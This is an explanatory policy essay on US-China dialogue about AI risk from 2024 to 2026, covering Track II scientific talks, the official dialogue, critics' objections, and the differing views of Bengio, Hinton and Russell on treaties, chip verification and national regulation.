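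Later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but they held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* records several Chinese appeals for cooperation in the meantime, including one by Fu at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to establish an official dialogue.

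Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Geopolitechs gives much of the credit to the alarm over Claude Mythos. This judgment carries some weight because it comes from a participant in Track II talks, who might have been tempted to credit the talks instead. It also fits the history of the test ban, which came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

The scientists may still have influenced what officials proposed once the officials were alarmed. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting in 2024. Days before the May summit, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre suggested a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and in September the governments agreed to set one up. But Washington and Moscow had opened a hotline in 1963, so officials hardly needed scientists to suggest the idea. The timing is consistent with influence from Track II talks, but there is no direct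 evidence that any IDAIS meeting caused the official dialogue.

Progress since May has been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session during trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry said follow-up discussions would also take place through the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That could repeat the problem of Geneva unless the negotiators bring technical experts.

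During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the governments announced that the next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two governments would share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Such a channel is close to the limited cooperation Hinton has in mind. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

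Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower rule covering only "major" military operations. Xiong's report, from Chinese state media, includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained by late November how the agreement would work. It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

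## Replies to the charge that the talks are naive

On 29 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in Washington on the dangers of AI. Two of the four speakers joined from China: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has signed IDAIS statements, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including them. Fox News described the two as officials linked to China's science ministry. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reports that a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy".

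Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too. That answers the complaint about who was invited, but not the worry that America would lose by cooperating. Bessent doesn't seem to have objected to talking itself. He wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, and by September he was leading the American side in official AI talks with China.

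The people who run Track II talks don't claim to trust the other side either. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of Brookings' own talks with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". So critics have to show that talks would harm America even if the American participants were suspicious from the start.

### China would cheat

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this charge carefully. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May summit, supports dialogue but warns against signing anything. If one side can easily leave a treaty or cheat on it, the treaty hurts the side that keeps it. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after other navies had spent a decade planning their fleets around its limits on battleship tonnage. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it in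 secret. R Street expects AI to allow both kinds of defection, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage to measure and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks like one that doesn't.

Bengio concedes much of this in his 2024 essay. He writes that a treaty needs a common interest and some way to verify compliance. Verification is hard for AI, he says, because it is mostly software, which is easy to modify and hide. He would therefore control the hardware. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Inspectors can count chips, so a treaty could limit them as naval treaties limited battleship tonnage.

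In the scheme Bengio describes, each high-end chip would run only code approved by an authority that both sides had chosen. A protected part of the chip could check a program's digital signature before running it, much as a phone checks an app. The scheme would also need other measures, since these checks would be of little use if a factory could secretly make chips without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for gathering chips in known places, monitoring their production and verifying what their owners use them for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, suggests spot checks on shipments as a backup.

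Bengio says chip controls could fail if training came to need far less computation, or if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose a dangerous model takes 20,000 advanced chips to train, and inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000. If better methods cut the computation a hundredfold, 200 chips would be enough, and a government could hide those in an office building. A thief with the weights could skip training, which the controls restrict, and use or adapt the model with little computing power and without the latest chips. Bengio therefore wants much stronger security at AI companies, and he doesn't present any of these tools as a complete solution.

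Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a country that helps design the verification system could build in a hidden flaw and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws. China could also make its own chips without locks, and the scheme would then depend on inspecting Chinese factories.

Even good inspectors are useful only if they find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how long a verified pause between two AI powers could last. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and, at the beginning of the pause, would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the same work would take less than six months. As the time to respond shrinks,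 each side needs more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months, while doubling that cost means the agreement is never worth making. If the two countries also carry out matched safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months. All of these periods are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed for the United States and China.

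The numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the problem, so the exact dates are not a sound basis for planning. They are probably too favorable to a treaty, because Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring takes but leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which was Hinton's main objection when he spoke to Dearlove.

Bengio's reply answers the claim that a treaty must rest on trust. It doesn't yet show that a treaty would work, because ways of verifying how a country uses its chips are at an early stage, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. R Street's advice against signing a broad treaty is therefore reasonable for now. Its naval example is less worrying than its Soviet one, though, because a paused AI company would keep its chips and staff and could restart much faster than a country can build battleships. R Street doesn't object to talks, and scientists from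 both sides could use them to work on verification.

### China would gain know-how or looser export controls

People have suspected since at least January 2024 that China uses safety talks to get something else. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held confidential talks with Chinese experts in Geneva the previous year. Employees of those companies know more commercially valuable secrets than most professors do. A few company employees have also signed IDAIS statements, so the concern applies to IDAIS as well.

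The official talks of 2024 provide better evidence of an ulterior motive. The Chinese delegates wanted America to lift its controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and runs Track II talks with Chinese experts. He supports official dialogue but rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which America would ease its controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. Such a deal would be lopsided, because America couldn't take the chips back if China broke its promises, and might never find out that it had.

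The scientists respond by choosing carefully what they share. The fullest version of this reply is a paper by Bucknall, Bengio, Singer and colleagues. Two of their co-authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so the paper isn't a neutral assessment. For each area of research, it considers whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

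| Area of cooperation | Example | Main risks | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Hidden flaws, and inspectors who learn about a site's security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries that bend the rules to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | Use of the same equipment to build dangerous systems | Harder |
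| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Techniques or secrets that help the rival | Harder |

The paper also gives a precedent for a leading country sharing safety technology with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

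AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the rest of the technology. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also makes models perform better. Hinton's proposal to share research on benevolent AI could face the same difficulty. The paper doesn't assess that kind of research in detail, so it doesn't establish whether rivals could share it at low risk.

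The governments have also started with methods of testing models, as Singer had recommended. This is one of the harder areas, because the techniques that get the best performance out of a model in a test can also be used to improve it. When researchers told models to "think step by step", for instance, the models did much better on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. Singer would not have either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

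In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

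If the accusation is true, it weakens the case against scientific meetings, because Chinese companies have a much better source of know-how than a few dozen academics drafting a statement. It also makes Bengio's treaty harder to achieve, because distillation is one way to make training cheaper, and he said cheaper training was one of two things that could defeat controls on chips.

The charge about export controls applies more to the official talks than to IDAIS. Looser chip controls are not among the main requests in the IDAIS statements. But the two governments now discuss AI safety during trade negotiations, where officials are used to exchanging concessions, so a "chips for safety" deal is more likely to come from those negotiations than from IDAIS.

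### Caution would let China win

Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Large AI companies repeat the warning in advertisements and policy papers. They have an obvious interest in doing so, because a government that fears losing a race is less likely to regulate them, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* gives the argument behind it, which is that China would not match an American slowdown, and the country that leads in AI will write the rules for everyone else. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously could accept this argument and conclude that the more careful country must stay ahead.

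Hinton accepted part of it in 2023. He told CNN in May that year that he hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. (Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, lists him among the signatories by mistake.)

Russell thinks people who see AI as a race with China are wrong about both the country and the goal. He denies that China leaves AI unregulated, and he told Jin in Shanghai in July 2025 that he wanted to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to build superintelligence first. He said that AI people can trust and keep under control is "the only technology that has value".

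Others make a similar point about China's aims. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, discusses China's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. Xue told Sanders's panel that the contest was a global one to make safe, reliable and useful models, rather than a race between America and China. Both have reasons to present China favourably, but Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* also finds a difference in emphasis, with America ahead in AI agents and China in physical AI, which includes robots.

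China does have rules on AI, including labelling of AI-generated content and testing before release, but Xue's account suggests that officials don't apply them very harshly. Regulators act quickly, accept some gaps and avoid heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger. He acknowledged "weaknesses and problems here and there". The main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and the tests are largely about what a chatbot says, including on politics. A Chinese company could follow all these rules and still build a system that nobody could control.

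There is some evidence that Chinese developers take the worst risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia AI to write a framework for managing them, and runs its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the test results similar to his company's. But neither the framework nor the tests show that China would slow down. Singer, like Bengio, expects Chinese models to match Claude Mythos's hacking abilities soon. Russell is right that China has rules, but he hasn't shown that China would hold back if America did.

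Gan's model gives some support to each side of this argument. In it, a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for 12 months, so a short delay wouldn't immediately hand China the lead. But if the rival keeps racing, some national safety rules make the leader's AI safer while raising the risk to the world. These rules slow the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up and its systems are very capable and dangerous. This is a serious objection to regulating alone, but also a reason to seek an agreement, since both countries gain in the model when both hold back.

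### Bengio on autocracy

Bengio takes the fear of Chinese power seriously. In the 2024 essay he says democracies, he believes, protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he calls the rivalry with China "a tragic dilemma". Autocratic governments already use AI for propaganda and surveillance. He writes that more advanced AI could keep them in power and even lead to "an autocratic world government". He didn't think the technology was necessarily far off. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written for the Aspen Strategy Group in October 2024, he considered human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks likely if recent trends continued.

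In 2024 he answered the fear mainly by pointing out that everyone loses if AI escapes control. That is true, but it doesn't address the possibility that China keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate others. By 2026 he had a fuller answer. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that no one company or government should control the most powerful AI. He proposed that a coalition of perhaps ten governments develop it together under a treaty, so that one "bad apple" couldn't take over. Ideally, democracies would start the coalition and non-democracies would join later.

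Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, objected that the members might join forces to oppress everyone else, or that leaders might use the AI against their own people. Bengio replied that the founding agreement must be clear about its purpose, and admitted there was no guarantee. His proposal would protect against American as well as Chinese domination, which may make it more attractive to the rest of the world than to Washington. The first members would probably not include China or, under its current policy, the United States, so the group would need another way to restrain the two countries that lead AI development.

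### Where the three scientists disagree

All three support the talks but expect different results from them. Bengio wants treaties with verification. He told 80,000 Hours that governments could then prefer a treaty to no treaty even if they didn't trust each other.

Hinton expects much less from governments. He told Dearlove in 2025 that he foresees shared research but no halt and no inspection of servers. He would like countries to do more than he predicts. In October 2025 he, Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. Zeng told Sanders's panel that he and Xue also backed the statement.

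Hinton also expects countries to give away safety methods gladly, while Bengio thinks the methods could be useful in bargaining. In the same 2026 interview, Bengio said that countries with more reliable AI would have "a card to trade" with the great powers. A country that intends to trade its safety methods has a reason not to share them freely.

Russell puts more weight on regulation. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He believes the head of every major AI company wants to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. A national law could let these executives disarm by binding all their domestic competitors at once. It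 wouldn't bind companies in China, so under Russell's remedy a country that acted alone would risk being overtaken, just as a company would.

Critics of national AI laws object that China won't follow suit. Bengio's proposed treaties are meant to solve that problem, but they depend on how much a country can prove about its AI without letting its rival see everything else, and he and Hinton disagree about that. If Hinton is right that inspectors would need access to everything, the objection to national laws will remain, and shared research may be the most that talks can produce. If locked chips or similar methods can prove a few important facts and keep the rest secret, governments could also agree on limits.
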